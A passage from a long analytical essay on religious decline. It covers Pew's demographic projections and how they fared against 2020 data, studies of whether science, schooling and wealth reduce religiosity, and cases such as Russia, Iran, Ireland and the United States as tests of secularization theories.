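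In a later model, religion can survive nationally. Crokidakis (2024), in *Nonequilibrium phase transitions and absorbing states*, separates committed believers from people who keep a religious label without much commitment, much like the fuzzy middle group in Voas's work. Committed believers lose interest spontaneously at a rate *p*. All other changes happen through contact. Committed believers win back the uncommitted and convert the unaffiliated, and the unaffiliated draw the uncommitted away from religion. If *p* is higher than the rate *w* at which committed believers convert the unaffiliated, religion disappears. If *p* is somewhat lower than *w*, all three groups survive, and if it is lower still, the unaffiliated disappear.

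Crokidakis fitted the model to figures for Presbyterian communicants in Northern Ireland from 1951 to 2011 and got a *p* of 0.043 and a *w* of 0.047. At those values, committed believers would eventually level off at about 9% of the population and the unaffiliated at about 89%. But if believers lost interest only a tenth faster, religion would die out. The model has four adjustable numbers and was fitted to only seven observations, which is too few to determine which of these futures is more likely. A good fit to past decline is therefore weak evidence of where the decline will end.

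### Projecting each age group

Demographers calculate what would happen if current rates continued, rather than asking how religion ends. Hackett and colleagues used cohort-component projection, the standard method for forecasting population, and added religious switching. They began with the 2010 population of 198 countries and territories, sorted by age, sex and religion, and moved each group forward in time.

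A hypothetical population starts with 1,000 religious women in their early twenties. Over the next five years, 5 die, 10 emigrate and 100 leave religion, while 20 religious immigrants of the same age arrive and 15 others take up religion. The demographers would count 920 religious women in the next age group. They would also estimate how many children these women have and count them as religious, because the method assumes that children inherit their mother's religion. Some of these children switch when they reach early adulthood.

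Birth rates and age strongly favoured religion. Religious women were having an average of 2.59 children each, compared with 1.65 for unaffiliated women, and the median ages of the two groups were 28 and 34. Switching favoured the unaffiliated, who were projected to gain 97 million people and lose 36 million between 2010 and 2050, for a net gain of 61 million. This was small compared with the 2.4 billion people the world was projected to add in that period. The unaffiliated share was therefore projected to fall from 16.4% to 13.2%.

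Hackett and colleagues also tried other switching rates. The unaffiliated share still fell, to 14.3%, when they raised switching in favour of the unaffiliated by 50%, and it fell to 12.2% when they raised switching in favour of religion by the same proportion. The range is narrow partly because the team had switching data for only 70 countries, with 43% of the world's people. They assumed no switching in India or in China, home to 62% of the unaffiliated by their count, so the 50% increases had no effect in either country.

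### Checking the 2015 projection against 2020

The projection was 8.6 points too low for 2020, mostly because the 2010 figure it started from was later revised. It implied a share of 15.6% in 2020, a quarter of the way from 16.4% to 13.2%, and Pew's figure for that year was 24.2%. The revision, mostly due to China's recount, raised the 2010 figure to 23.3% and accounts for 6.9 points of the gap. The remaining 1.7 points are forecast error, because the share was projected to fall by 0.8 points and instead rose by 0.9. Applying the projected rate of decline to the revised starting level gives an error of 2.0 points, so the estimate of forecast error doesn't depend much on the method of correction.

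That error amounts to roughly 130 to 160 million people. The projection did worse than a forecast of no change, which would have been wrong by 0.9 points. Even the scenario with 50% more switching implied a fall.

Pew Research Center's *The Future of World Religions* (2015) applies the same model to each major religion, and some of its projections were much more accurate. The expected changes below are a quarter of the projected 40-year changes.

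| Share of population | Expected change, 2010–2020 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims, world | About +1.7 points | +1.8 points |
| Hindus, world | About 0 | 0 |
| Christians, world | About 0 | −1.8 points |
| Unaffiliated, world | −0.8 points | +0.9 points |
| Unaffiliated, United States | About +2.5 points | +13.2 points |

The demographers' projections were accurate for Muslims and Hindus, who rarely switch religion, but wrong for Christians and the unaffiliated, whose numbers depend heavily on switching.

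Pew Research Center's projection was more accurate about which countries would lose their Christian majorities than about when. It listed eight that would do so by 2050. Five of them, Australia, France, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, already had by 2020. The other three on the list were Benin, Bosnia-Herzegovina and Macedonia. Uruguay, which was not on the list, had also lost its Christian majority by 2020.

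Hackett and colleagues warned that missing data on China might distort their results, but they expected the error to go the other way. They thought religion might be growing there through conversion, as Yang believed, which might make the unaffiliated share of the world's population fall even faster than projected.

### The United States, 30 years early

The biggest miss was in North America. Hackett and colleagues projected that the number of unaffiliated people there would rise from 59 million in 2010 to 111 million in 2050. The United States alone had about 101 million in 2020. Canada's 2021 census counted more than 12 million people with no religion, so the region passed the 2050 figure about three decades early.

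The recount for China does not explain the error in the U.S. projection, because Pew's 2010 estimate for the United States stayed at about 16%. The move to online interviews may explain some of the error, since the religiously unaffiliated share in the General Social Survey jumped from 23% in 2018 to 29% in 2021. But even after subtracting that whole jump from Pew's figures, the U.S. unaffiliated share still rose by about 7 points during the decade, nearly three times as much as projected.

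Pew Research Center's *Modeling the Future of Religion in America* (2022) reports that the religious makeup of the United States in 2020 already looked much as Pew's demographers had expected it to look in 2050. It attributes the error to their assumption that people would keep changing religious affiliation at a steady rate, when in fact the rate had increased. The demographers knew at the time that this assumption was probably too cautious for the United States, but they wanted to apply the same rule to every country with data.

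The acceleration was fairly easy to foresee. Among Americans in their early thirties who had grown up Christian, 8% were unaffiliated in 1990 and 23% in 2010. A straight line through those two figures gives 30.5% for 2020, close to the actual 31%. The demographers' model included all the right components, but it held the most important one constant, the rate at which people raised Christian became unaffiliated.

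Cruder methods would have done better than the detailed 2015 projection, which implied that about 19% of Americans would be religiously unaffiliated in 2020. The General Social Survey found that 9% were unaffiliated in 1993, and Pew's estimate for 2010 was 16.5%. A straight line through those points reaches 21% in 2020, and the S-curve of Abrams and colleagues reaches 23%. The actual share was 30%, so all three figures were much too low.

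### Pew's scenarios to 2070

For their 2022 report, the demographers replaced the single projection with four main scenarios, which differ in how often young adults change religion. In the first, switching continues at its recent rates, with 31% of people who grow up Christian becoming unaffiliated by age 30 and 21% of those who grow up without a religion becoming Christian. In the second, each generation of Christians leaves at a higher rate than the last, until only about half of those who grow up Christian stay. In the third, the rate keeps rising past that limit. In the fourth, nobody changes religion after 2020.

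| Scenario | Unaffiliated, 2025 | Unaffiliated, 2040 | Unaffiliated, 2070 | Christian, 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady switching | 32% | 36% | 41% | 46% |
| Rising switching, with a limit | 32% | 38% | 48% | 39% |
| Rising switching, no limit | 32% | 39% | 52% | 35% |
| No switching | 31% | 33% | 34% | 54% |

All four scenarios start from a 2020 population that was 64% Christian and 30% unaffiliated. The limit on disaffiliation in the second scenario comes from a comparison with 79 other countries, where the lowest retention rates were 49% in Britain and 52% in France. Pew Research Center thought the second scenario fitted recent patterns best. It called the last scenario unrealistic and included it only to show the effect of age. Even if nobody leaves Christianity, the Christian share of the population falls ten points by 2070 because Christians are older, on average, than other Americans.

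The scenario that the demographers considered unrealistic is the closest so far, because religious affiliation among American adults has fallen by only about one percentage point since 2020. But the scenarios' projections for 2025 differ by only a point, and a survey can easily be off by that much. The scenarios will be hard to tell apart before the late 2030s.

The scenarios also omit any rise in the number of people who become Christian, because there was no such trend to measure. According to the report, a revival is possible, and wars, economic crises or social movements might start one. The four lines all slope downwards, and the space between them covers only the outcomes that follow from the switching patterns of the previous 30 years, though a reader may take it for the full range of likely outcomes.

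Four further scenarios show that little except switching matters over this period. Each changed one assumption in the steady-switching scenario, so that every mother passed on her religion, all groups had the same birth rate, migration ended, or nobody over 30 switched. The Christian share in 2070 stayed between 46% and 48%. Migration mainly affected other religions, which would make up about 8% of the population without it instead of 13%.

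### Births, migration and changing rates

The two methods predict different long-run outcomes because they treat switching differently. In a cohort-component projection with steady switching, a fixed percentage of each group leaves. Suppose a country is 90% religious, and in each generation 31% of people from religious homes leave while 21% of people from secular homes join. With equal birth rates, the religious share falls to 64%, then 52%, 46% and 43%, and settles at about 40%. The decline slows because, as the religious group shrinks, it has fewer members who could leave, and more people grow up outside it and might join.

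The effect of religious switching depends on the sizes of the groups as well as the rates at which people switch. In the United States in 2019, 23% of adults who had grown up Christian had become unaffiliated, while 27% of adults who had grown up without a religion had become Christian. Christianity nevertheless lost about 50 million people and gained fewer than 8 million, because seven times as many Americans had grown up Christian as had grown up without a religion. The unaffiliated lose this advantage as the two groups become more equal in size. Even in the scenario with unlimited acceleration, about a quarter of Americans would be Christian in 2100.

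In the model of Abrams and colleagues, a group's power to attract people shrinks along with the group, so there is no such balance. Recent American history looks more like their version. Between 1990 and 2020, as the unaffiliated population grew much larger, the share of young adults leaving Christianity nearly quadrupled, and the share of those raised without a religion who became Christian fell from 44% to 21%. A larger secular population may well have made leaving easier. But people leaving religion also made that population larger, so the figures can't show how much of the acceleration came from size alone.

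Abrams and colleagues left out births and migration, so in their model a religion can gain members only by converting people who have none. This omission matters even in the Netherlands. The Dutch census of 1879 counted 49 Muslims. By 2008 there were 825,000, mostly because of immigration from Indonesia, Turkey, Morocco and Suriname. In 2025 the average Dutch Muslim was 38, compared with 58 for Catholics. Without Muslims, about 62% of the Dutch would be unaffiliated instead of 58%.

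Birth rates could still make the unaffiliated share of the world's population fall by 2050, as Hackett and colleagues projected. About two-thirds of unaffiliated people live in China. The chapter on the unaffiliated in Pew Research Center's *The Future of World Religions* projects that China's share of the world's population will fall to 14% by 2050, from about 18% in 2020. If 90% of Chinese people remain unaffiliated, that fall alone would lower the world's unaffiliated share by nearly four percentage points. To offset that, the unaffiliated share in the rest of the world would have to rise from just under 10% to between 13% and 14%.

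## Studies of whether science, schooling and wealth reduce religion

Demographers can project how many people will leave religion without knowing why. The thinkers who predicted religion's decline attributed it mainly to science, education and wealth, and researchers have tested all three. Comparisons of scientists with the public, or of rich countries with poor ones, are the weakest tests because these groups also differ in many other ways. The strongest tests, which are close to experiments, compare children affected by a school reform with children born a year too early for it.

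### What scientists believe

If science undermines religion, scientists should be among the first to lose their faith. James Leuba's 1914 survey, which Larson and Witham adapted in the 1990s, went to 1,000 scientists listed in the directory *American Men of Science*, including 400 it marked as eminent. About three-quarters replied. Leuba asked about a God who answers prayer and about life after death, and he repeated both questions in 1933. In *The Conflict Between Religion and Science*, Brown (2003) compared the results using Leuba's own books.

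| Scientists who believe in | 1914 | 1933 | 1996–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| God, whole sample | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| God, eminent scientists | 32% | 15% | 7% |
| Life after death, whole sample | 51% | – | 38% |

Larson and Witham give 28% instead of 32% for eminent scientists in 1914, but that figure covers only half of Leuba's sample.

In 1997 Larson and Witham concluded that Leuba had been wrong to expect disbelief to grow, and newspapers repeated this in articles such as the Los Angeles Times' *Science Hasn't Reduced Religiosity, Study Says*. Brown finds the conclusion puzzling, since belief in God held up only among less eminent scientists. Leuba also expected religion to change rather than vanish. He hoped for churches that kept ritual and music but gave up the God who answers prayer, and he thought fundamentalist churches would last a long time.

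The samples differ too much for either side to be confident. Half of Larson and Witham's scientists were biologists and the rest were mathematicians, physicists and astronomers, while Leuba's included many chemists and engineers. Larson and Witham describe engineers as about as religious as the general public, so leaving them out probably lowered the 1996 figure. Their eminent scientists were members of the National Academy of Sciences, a more select group than Leuba's, which probably exaggerates the fall in belief among top scientists. Leuba's question was also narrow. NCSE's *Do Scientists Really Reject God?* points out that when Larson and Witham used a Gallup question about evolution instead, 40% of scientists said God had guided it.

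Even a perfect series of surveys could not show that science caused the disbelief. Leuba himself thought eminent scientists believed less mainly because they were more independent-minded, not because they knew more. He also thought their subject mattered, because physicists find fixed laws in lifeless matter, while biologists and psychologists find them in living things and minds as well, which leaves less to attribute to God. This fitted his 1914 results, in which 35% of eminent physical scientists believed in God but only 17% of eminent biologists. But in the 1996 sample, physicists and astronomers believed least, at 22%. And when Leuba surveyed people listed in *Who's Who in America* in 1935, 64% of the bankers believed in God but only 32% of the writers, about the same as the biologists, though the writers had presumably not lost their faith through scientific work.

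Scientists' beliefs also depend on where they live. Ecklund, Johnson and colleagues, in *Religion Among Scientists in International Context*, surveyed 9,422 biologists and physicists in eight countries and regions. In most of them, scientists were more secular than the public, though in four of the eight over half of scientists considered themselves religious. Vision's *Are Scientists Nonbelievers?* gives the shares who said there is no God:

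| | Public | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| France | 17% | 51% |
| United Kingdom | 10% | 40% |
| United States | 4% | 35% |
| Hong Kong | 55% | 26% |

Scientists in Hong Kong are much less likely than other people there to be atheists. The content of science can't by itself explain this, because physics is the same in Hong Kong as in France. A better explanation is that science attracts different kinds of people in different societies. Most of the scientists saw science and religion as separate spheres that do not conflict.

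Steve Bruce, the sociologist who forecast the end of British Methodism, argued in *God Is Dead* (2002) that his theory of secularization does not depend on science refuting belief. He thinks conflict between science and religion matters less than religious diversity, which Berger stressed, or technology, which gives people fewer occasions to ask for God's help. In his view, most people who drift away from religion become indifferent rather than convinced atheists. Weber and Wilson had argued along similar lines before him, so he did not invent this position to explain away devout scientists. But it means that surveys of scientists' beliefs can neither support his theory nor count against it.

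### Internet use

Dennett expected the internet to undermine religion by putting facts within everyone's reach. In 2014 the computer scientist Allen Downey looked for such an effect in the General Social Survey. Americans who spent more time online were less likely to have a religion, even when Downey compared people of similar age, income, education and upbringing. He estimated that internet use could account for about a fifth of the fall in religious affiliation between 1990 and 2010, less religious upbringings for about a quarter, and the growth of college education for about a twentieth.

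Using another national survey, the sociologist Paul McClure found in 2017 that heavier internet users were more often unaffiliated and less likely to believe that only one religion is true, but attended services about as often as other people. Heavy television viewers attended less but were no more open to other faiths. Television seems to take time away from church, while the internet may affect belief more as Berger thought pluralism does, by making people aware of alternatives.

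Both studies rely on correlations, which could have other causes. People who spend a lot of time online may be more curious or less tied to their neighbours, and researchers can adjust only for what a survey measured. Some people may also go online because they have already begun to doubt and want to find others who have too.

The timing doesn't fit the internet explanation well either. Affiliation was already falling quickly in the 1990s, when most American homes were offline, and it levelled off after 2020, when nearly all Americans were online. The internet may have sped up an existing decline, but the evidence for even that is weak. Comparing towns that got fast connections in different years would be a better test.

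### Security and wealth

Researchers have done far more to test Norris and Inglehart's theory of existential security. *Rising Security and Religious Decline* (Molteni 2024) reviews several dozen studies and groups them by whether they look at countries or individuals, and whether they compare different cases or follow the same ones over time.

| Question | Evidence in Molteni's review |
|---|---|
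| Are people in more secure countries less religious? | Yes, consistently |
| Does a country become less religious as it becomes more secure? | Mixed |
| Are insecure people more religious than others around them? | Slightly |
| Do people become more religious when their own lives get worse? | Hardly, except after losing a partner |

Norris and Inglehart found that people pray and attend services more in less secure countries, where infant mortality and inequality are high and doctors are few. But these countries also tend to have less schooling, fewer cities and less access to information, so researchers often can't separate these influences. The pattern also depends on comparing very different places. When Molteni compared countries only with others on the same continent, their level of security no longer explained how religious they were.

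Studies that follow countries over time have produced conflicting results. In one study of Christian-majority countries around the world, attendance fell as national income and life expectancy rose, while welfare spending made no difference. The strongest predictor was the expansion of higher education, which isn't part of the security theory. In another study, of a few European countries, more social spending went with lower attendance, but economic growth no longer mattered after the researcher allowed for the general trend. *Modern social conditions are not the cause of decrease in religiosity* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of surveys from 1989 to 2020 in which increases in a country's security, education or urban population did not predict a fall in its religiosity.

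Disasters come closer to an experiment, because people don't choose them. An earthquake struck New Zealand between two rounds of a survey that followed the same people, and religious faith rose in the worst-hit region while it fell elsewhere. During the Indonesian financial crisis of the late 1990s, more people attended Koranic schools. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Google searches for prayer rose by 30% worldwide. But most of these effects were small and soon faded, as did the effect of the attacks of 11 September 2001 on young Americans. Bruce and Voas looked for religious revivals after crises in Britain and found none that lasted.

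A survey of 2,767 Ukrainians in September 2023, during the war, found a weaker effect still. According to the abstract on MetaTOC, exposure to the war and feelings of insecurity were associated with slightly more spiritual practice, but not with more belief in the supernatural. In a 2024 study, Martin Lang and Radim Chvaja tested insecurity against the spread of rational thinking and found only a slight effect of insecurity. The study was assessed by PCI RR, a review service for studies whose plans are made public beforehand.

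Personal misfortune also has little effect on religiosity. Of the events studied, losing a partner has the most consistent effect, and it raises the chance that someone attends services monthly by only about four percentage points. In a long-running British survey, people whose income rose became slightly less religious, but people whose income fell did not become more religious.

Molteni concludes that security probably matters in childhood, if it matters at all. Parents who feel safe may make less effort to raise their children in a religion, and those children then have no familiar faith to turn to in a crisis. In Italy, people with Covid-19 in the family prayed more and attended more services, but only if they had been raised religiously. An effect in childhood would explain why rich and poor people within a country are about equally religious while rich and poor countries differ so much.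 It also fits the evidence that religion declines mainly as less religious generations replace more religious ones.

He adds that security may work like a staircase. Moving from the conditions of Rwanda to those of Sweden could set off a secular transition, but once it has begun, further gains in security add nothing, so comparing France with Belgium is no use. This is a sensible reading of confusing results. But Molteni gives no figure for how much security is needed to start the transition, and he accepts that almost all Muslim-majority countries are exceptions, because many have become moderately secure without becoming less religious.

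### Inglehart's second explanation

Inglehart's own data also caused problems for the theory. He and Norris found that people in 33 of 49 countries became more religious between 1981 and 2007. The increase fit the theory in the former communist countries, where living standards had collapsed, but religiosity also rose in most developing countries, many of which were getting richer. In *Giving Up on God*, Inglehart (2021) concluded that industrialization and scientific knowledge "were not causing religion to disappear". But between 2007 and about 2020, 43 of the same 49 countries became less religious.

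To explain the turn, Inglehart gave more weight to norms about sex and family. In his account in *Why is religion suddenly declining?* (Oxford University Press, 2020), women once had to bear five to eight children to keep the population stable, because so many children died. The major religions therefore encouraged large families and condemned divorce, abortion, contraception and homosexuality. When nearly all children survive, these rules lose their purpose, but people raised with them are slow to abandon them. Once enough people who grew up in safety reach adulthood, individual choice becomes the dominant norm, and religions that still defend the old rules quickly lose support. Inglehart also blamed politics and church scandals for part of the American decline.

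A tipping point would explain how decades of slow improvement could lead to a sudden fall. But Inglehart added it after seeing the fall, and people may also accept divorce and homosexuality because they have left religion. He kept the older theory's prediction of a possible reversal, but he thought it would take a pandemic lasting decades or an enduring depression, so Covid-19 was too short to test the prediction.

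Inglehart's most striking figure was probably wrong. Third Space's *Is religion really in decline across the world?* quotes him as reporting that Americans' average rating of the importance of God in their lives had fallen from 8.2 out of 10 to 4.6. But *Global, regional and country-level trends in religiosity and atheism* (2021) explains that the World Values Survey had miscoded some American answers collected with a mobile phone app, which made the country look less religious than it was. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) lists answers from a later version of the 2017 data, and these average about 6.7 before weighting. That makes the fall about 1.5 points instead of 3.6. The survey's organizers published an amendment to Inglehart's article in February 2021. The error hardly affects his count of 43 countries, since it could change the result for only one of them, but his claim that the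 most dramatic shift had occurred in the United States depends on it.

### Natural experiments with schooling

Educated people also differ from less educated people in family background, ambition and other ways, so comparing the two groups gives only weak evidence of what schooling does. Hungerman (2014), in *The effect of education on religion*, avoided this problem by using Canadian compulsory schooling laws. When a province raised its school-leaving age, it kept some teenagers in school who would have left if they had been born slightly earlier.

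Suppose a new law keeps 25 of every 100 pupils in school for one more year, and that people born in the affected years grow up to be one percentage point less likely to have a religion than those born just before them. Only a quarter of the pupils got the extra year, so its effect on them must have been four times as large, or four percentage points. This calculation works only if nothing else that affects religion changed along with the law, which is easier to believe when several provinces changed their laws at different times.

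Hungerman found that an additional year of schooling made people four percentage points less likely to identify with any religion. The share of Canadians with no religion rose from 4% in 1971 to 16% in 2001, according to Dawn (2014), and Hungerman calculates that increased schooling could explain most of the rise. Average schooling would have had to increase by three years to explain all 12 points. This extrapolation is less secure than the estimate itself, because the estimate comes from laws that affected teenagers who would otherwise have dropped out, and an extra year might affect university students quite differently.

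In *Education Promoted Secularization*, the economists Sascha Becker, Markus Nagler and Ludger Woessmann reached a similar conclusion about German cities from 1890 to 1930, when the number of times the average Protestant took communion each year fell by nearly a third. Cities with more pupils in advanced schools had higher church attendance, but when the economists compared each city with itself over time, attendance fell as enrolment grew.

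Church attendance can be higher in cities with more schooling and still fall within each city as schooling spreads. Suppose enrolment rises from 6% to 8% in one city while attendance falls from 40% to 36%, and in another enrolment rises from 2% to 3% while attendance falls from 30% to 28%. The first city has higher enrolment and higher attendance throughout, perhaps because of some long-standing difference between the two.

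School enrolment also grew before church attendance fell, which makes it less likely that secularization caused the expansion of schooling. Neither rising income nor urbanization was associated with falling attendance, which counts against wealth as the main cause, at least in Germany at that time. But this evidence is weaker than Hungerman's because no law assigned schooling to some cities and not others, so something else that spread along with advanced schools could have reduced attendance.

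### Science lessons and religion lessons

Neither study shows why schooling makes people less religious. Hungerman suggests higher earnings, exposure to science or contact with other cultures as possible reasons. *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (Arold, 2022) directly tested the effect of science. American states have expanded or cut the coverage of evolution in their science standards at different times, so Arold could compare pupils in neighbouring school years who spent the same time in school but learned different amounts about evolution.

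Arold reports in Education Next (2022) that comprehensive teaching of evolution, compared with none, raised pupils' approval of evolution in adulthood by 33 percentage points. It also raised their chance of working in the life sciences by 0.04 percentage points, an increase of 23% because so few people have such jobs. But it did not make them less religious. American believers have probably fought evolution harder than any other scientific idea, so if science lessons weakened religion by contradicting it, the effect should have appeared here.

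From the 1970s on, German states ended compulsory religious education at different times and let pupils choose an alternative. *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?*, by Arold, Woessmann and Larissa Zierow, compares the pupils affected with those who had just missed the change. It reports that the affected pupils grew up to be less religious, prayed and went to church less, and were less likely to belong to a church. The curriculum can therefore influence religion even when the length of schooling stays the same, though this effect came from ending a religious requirement rather than from adding science.

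The same reforms led to more equal gender roles, fewer marriages and fewer children. Inglehart thinks changing family norms weaken religion, but here a change in religious upbringing altered family life. He could still be right, since the influence may run both ways, but a correlation between the two trends would fit either explanation.

### Which links hold

The claim that schooling lowers religious affiliation has the strongest support. The main evidence against it is the international analysis that Hedrih describes, which found no such effect. But that analysis used national averages, in which an effect of this size would be hard to see. If every new birth cohort got an extra year of school and was four percentage points less likely to have a religion as a result, these cohorts would make up about a sixth of adults after ten years. The national figure would then have fallen by only about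 0.7 points, less than the usual sampling error of a survey. The effect may also differ between countries. Hungerman measured it in Canada, and an extra year of school might not reduce affiliation in Egypt or Nigeria, where lessons often include religion.

The link from scientific knowledge to disbelief, which Comte and many later forecasters relied on, is much weaker. Eminent American scientists are unusually irreligious, but teaching a generation of pupils about evolution did not make those pupils irreligious. Wealth and security help explain why Sweden is less religious than Rwanda, but they are poor predictors of which country will change next or when.

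Weber's version, in which trust in experts matters more than knowledge, remains possible. Longer schooling could build that trust even in pupils who forget their science. But this is hard to test, because no law has directly raised trust in experts among people born in one year and not among those born the year before.

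## Countries that broke the pattern and the explanations offered

Russia, Iran, Ireland and the United States all became more educated, more urban and richer during the twentieth century, yet religion in each changed in ways most forecasters had not expected. Sociologists have mainly offered four explanations: forecasters' mistake of treating Europe as typical, competition among churches, religion's role in defending a threatened people, and political backlash. They based each explanation on one or two countries, so a fair test is how well it explains the others.

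### The Soviet Union and Russia

The Soviet government tried to make the prediction of religion's decline come true. Berger recounts that Communist leaders debated whether to let religion wither away, as Marx had expected, or to speed up the process. Lenin took the second course from 1922. The state closed the monasteries and many parish churches, killed tens of thousands of clergy or sent them to labour camps, and sponsored groups such as the League of Militant Atheists.

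The Soviet census of January 1937 showed how far the state's campaign against religion had worked. Enumerators asked everyone aged 16 and over about religion, and about 55 million people, or 57% of those who answered, said they were believers. Their names were on the forms, and Stalin's Great Terror was beginning. The government suppressed the census and arrested its leading statisticians, mainly because the population total was millions lower than Stalin had announced. The next census, in 1939, omitted the question about religion.

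Fear probably kept some believers from admitting their faith, so the true share was probably above 57%, and the campaign had clearly failed by its own standard. But tens of millions of people now said they did not believe, when a generation earlier nearly everyone in the Russian Empire had belonged to a religion. Coercion seems to have sped up religious decline but left it far from complete.

In Russia after the Soviet collapse, religious affiliation rose far more than attendance, the other most common measure of religion. Surveys that Pew Research Center compiled in 2014 show that the share of Russians calling themselves Orthodox rose from 31% in 1991 to 72% in 2008, while the share attending services at least monthly rose only from 2% to 7%. The sociologist Andrew Greeley, whom Stark quotes, announced that "St. Vladimir has routed Karl Marx". The rise in affiliation supports his claim,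 but attendance was still so low in 2008 that a prediction of empty churches would have been nearly right.

### Iran

Iran modernized quickly under its last shah. Between 1956 and 1976, the urban share of the population rose from about 31% to 47%, and literacy rose from about 15% to nearly 50%. In 1979 a revolution put the clergy in charge of the state. This contradicted the expectation that religion would retreat from public life, but it did not show that individual Iranians had become more devout. The sociologist Vyacheslav Karpov, whose work Berger discusses, argues that the term "desecularization" should apply only where religion returns after a secular period, not where it was present all along. By that definition, Russia is a much better example than Iran, where most people outside the shah's elite had never been secular.

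Surveys of Iranians since then have produced very different results. Around 2000, about 27% said they went to a mosque weekly, compared with more than 40% of Egyptians and Jordanians. The census counts over 99% of Iranians as Muslim. In 2020 an online survey by GAMAAN, a research group based in the Netherlands, found that only 32% called themselves Shia Muslims and 22% had no religion. Iranians have good reason to hide unbelief from a government that punishes apostasy. But GAMAAN recruited its respondents through social media, and 8% called themselves Zoroastrian, which would mean millions of Zoroastrians in a country whose census had counted about 25,000.

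The most informative survey may be one that Iran's culture ministry conducted in 2023 and journalists later obtained. About 73% of respondents wanted religion separated from the state, up from about 31% in 2015. The ministry had no reason to exaggerate this shift, so the loss of support for clerical rule is much better established than any loss of faith.

### Ireland

About 90% of Irish Catholics attended Mass every week in the early 1970s, and about 85% still did in 1990. Ireland was then poorer than most of Western Europe but rich by world standards, and schooling had long been universal. Over the next decade, its income per head caught up with Britain's, and weekly attendance fell below 60% of the population. It has since fallen well below half. The Catholic share in the census fell more slowly, from 92% in 1991 to 84% in 2011 and 69% in 2022.

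The church in Ireland also lost authority over the law. In 1986, 63% of voters rejected allowing divorce. In 2015, 62% approved same-sex marriage, and in 2018, 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban on abortion. In 1985, a century of evidence would have supported a forecast that Irish religion would last.

### The United States

The United States had been a counterexample to the secularization thesis since the 1830s, when Alexis de Tocqueville wrote of those who predicted religion's decline that "the facts by no means accord with their theory". *Explaining Why More Americans Have No Religious Preference* (Hout and Fischer, 2014) traces the later growth in the share of adults with no religion. In the General Social Survey, that share stayed around 6% or 7% from 1973 until the late 1980s, then rose by about half a percentage point a year, from 8% in 1990 to 20% in 2012. It kept rising until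 it levelled off around 2020. Within a generation, this rise removed much of the support that the American case had given the thesis's critics for a century and a half.

### Europe as the exception

In *Secularism in retreat*, Berger (1996) explains his change of mind by describing his reaction to the very large first volume of the Fundamentalism Project, for which the MacArthur Foundation had paid several million dollars. He asked himself who found passionately religious people so strange that they needed explaining at such expense, and decided that it was professors at elite American universities. He thought the unusual group was these professors, not the Iranian mullahs.

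Berger argued that modern life takes away the certainties people used to live by, which many find hard to bear, so movements that offer certainty do well. He added that many people resent a secular elite that controls schools, courts and the media. He noted that churches which had adapted to modern opinion were shrinking, while those full of "reactionary supernaturalism" were growing. He saw Western Europe and the international class of educated people as the two exceptions.

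This fits Iran well, and it fits the return of Orthodox identity in Russia, though not the empty churches there. Berger also expected militant Islamic movements to have trouble staying hostile to modernity once they governed, and he thought this was already happening in Tehran. That forecast looks good. Ireland is harder for him to explain. He wrote that a secular "Euro-culture" had invaded Italy and Spain as they modernized, but admitted that this described the change without explaining it. Extending this account to Ireland would suggest that countries lose their religion as they modernize and join the European mainstream, which is close to the theory he was rejecting.

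Berger was least successful with the United States. He called its difference from Europe one of the most interesting puzzles in his field, but the gap had begun to narrow about five years before he wrote. His one confident forecast, that the world would be no less religious in the twenty-first century than it was in 1996, has held up better, largely because people in religious countries have had more children.

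In his 2001 reply, "The Curious Case of the Unnecessary Recantation", Steve Bruce argued that Berger's original theory explained what had happened in the industrial democracies of the West, and that religious enthusiasm in countries with a very different history could not refute it. He argued that the success of conservative American churches could not refute it either, since they could grow at the expense of liberal ones while religion as a whole declined. Berger wrote in 2015 that he admired Bruce's stubbornness but had not been persuaded to "recant my recantation".

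Pollack had another reason to think the recantation unnecessary. Berger said he had been "wrong about secularization, but right about pluralism", and still held that modernity inevitably produces a variety of beliefs and that variety undermines certainty. Together, these claims imply that modernization weakens religious conviction, which is the core of the theory he had given up. In his last years Berger answered that people can switch between secular and religious ways of thinking, much as a theatregoer returns to everyday life after the play. Pollack doubts that this always works, because some beliefs compete directly, such as the belief that the dead will rise and the belief that death is the end.

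Berger needed to withdraw his forecast, which had covered the whole world, but Bruce and Pollack are right that he could have kept his account of how pluralism works. Bruce's defence limits the theory to Western democracies, so we cannot use the theory to predict what will happen to religion in Iran or Nigeria.

### Competition among churches

Rodney Stark, Roger Finke and Laurence Iannaccone proposed a market theory in which demand for religion is fairly constant and competition determines how hard churches work to meet it. Stark traces Scandinavia's empty churches to medieval missions that baptized kings and nobles and largely ignored the peasants. When governments stop protecting one church, others can enter and serve people the old monopoly neglected. *Pluralism as Outcome* (Scheitle and Finke, 2009) gives the example of Taiwan, where the number of religious groups rose from 83 in 1990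 to 1,062 in 2004 after a new law lifted restrictions.

Iran fits the theory best, since Stark would expect a public to lose patience with a clergy that holds state power. Russia fits only in part. New groups arrived when controls ended, but the old national church gained the most, and attendance barely rose. *Religious Pluralism and Religious Participation* (Chaves and Gorski, 2001) reports that in the 1990s religious affiliation rose in Russia, fell in Hungary and Slovenia, and stayed level in Poland, although communist control had ended in all four.

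Ireland contradicts the theory in two ways. Its Catholic Church had a near-monopoly yet some of the highest attendance in Europe, and attendance collapsed as the Irish gained more alternatives. Stark and Iannaccone explained such cases by arguing that conflict between religious groups can energize churches as competition does. Lechner (1996), in *Rejoinder to Stark and Iannaccone*, objected when they used this argument to explain religious decline in the Netherlands. He called this "Heads, I win" and said they had replaced their theory with a different one. Chaves and Gorski note that conflict cannot explain every exception, since Italy and Austria also had higher attendance than Protestant countries without any struggle for national liberation.

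The United States inspired the theory, and its religious market has stayed open. The government counted 213 religious groups in 1926, and an encyclopedia listed more than 2,300 by 2009, though the two counts used different methods. Yet the share of Americans with no religious affiliation almost tripled between 1987 and 2012, which suggests that competition alone is not enough to keep a country religious.

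### The flaw in the tests

Researchers also tested the theory statistically, by checking whether religious participation is higher in towns or counties with more religious diversity. Most measured diversity with a pluralism index, the chance that two randomly chosen members of religious groups belong to different ones. Chaves and Gorski found 193 such analyses in 26 publications. Participation was higher in more diverse places in 60 of them, lower in 86, and not clearly related to diversity in 47.

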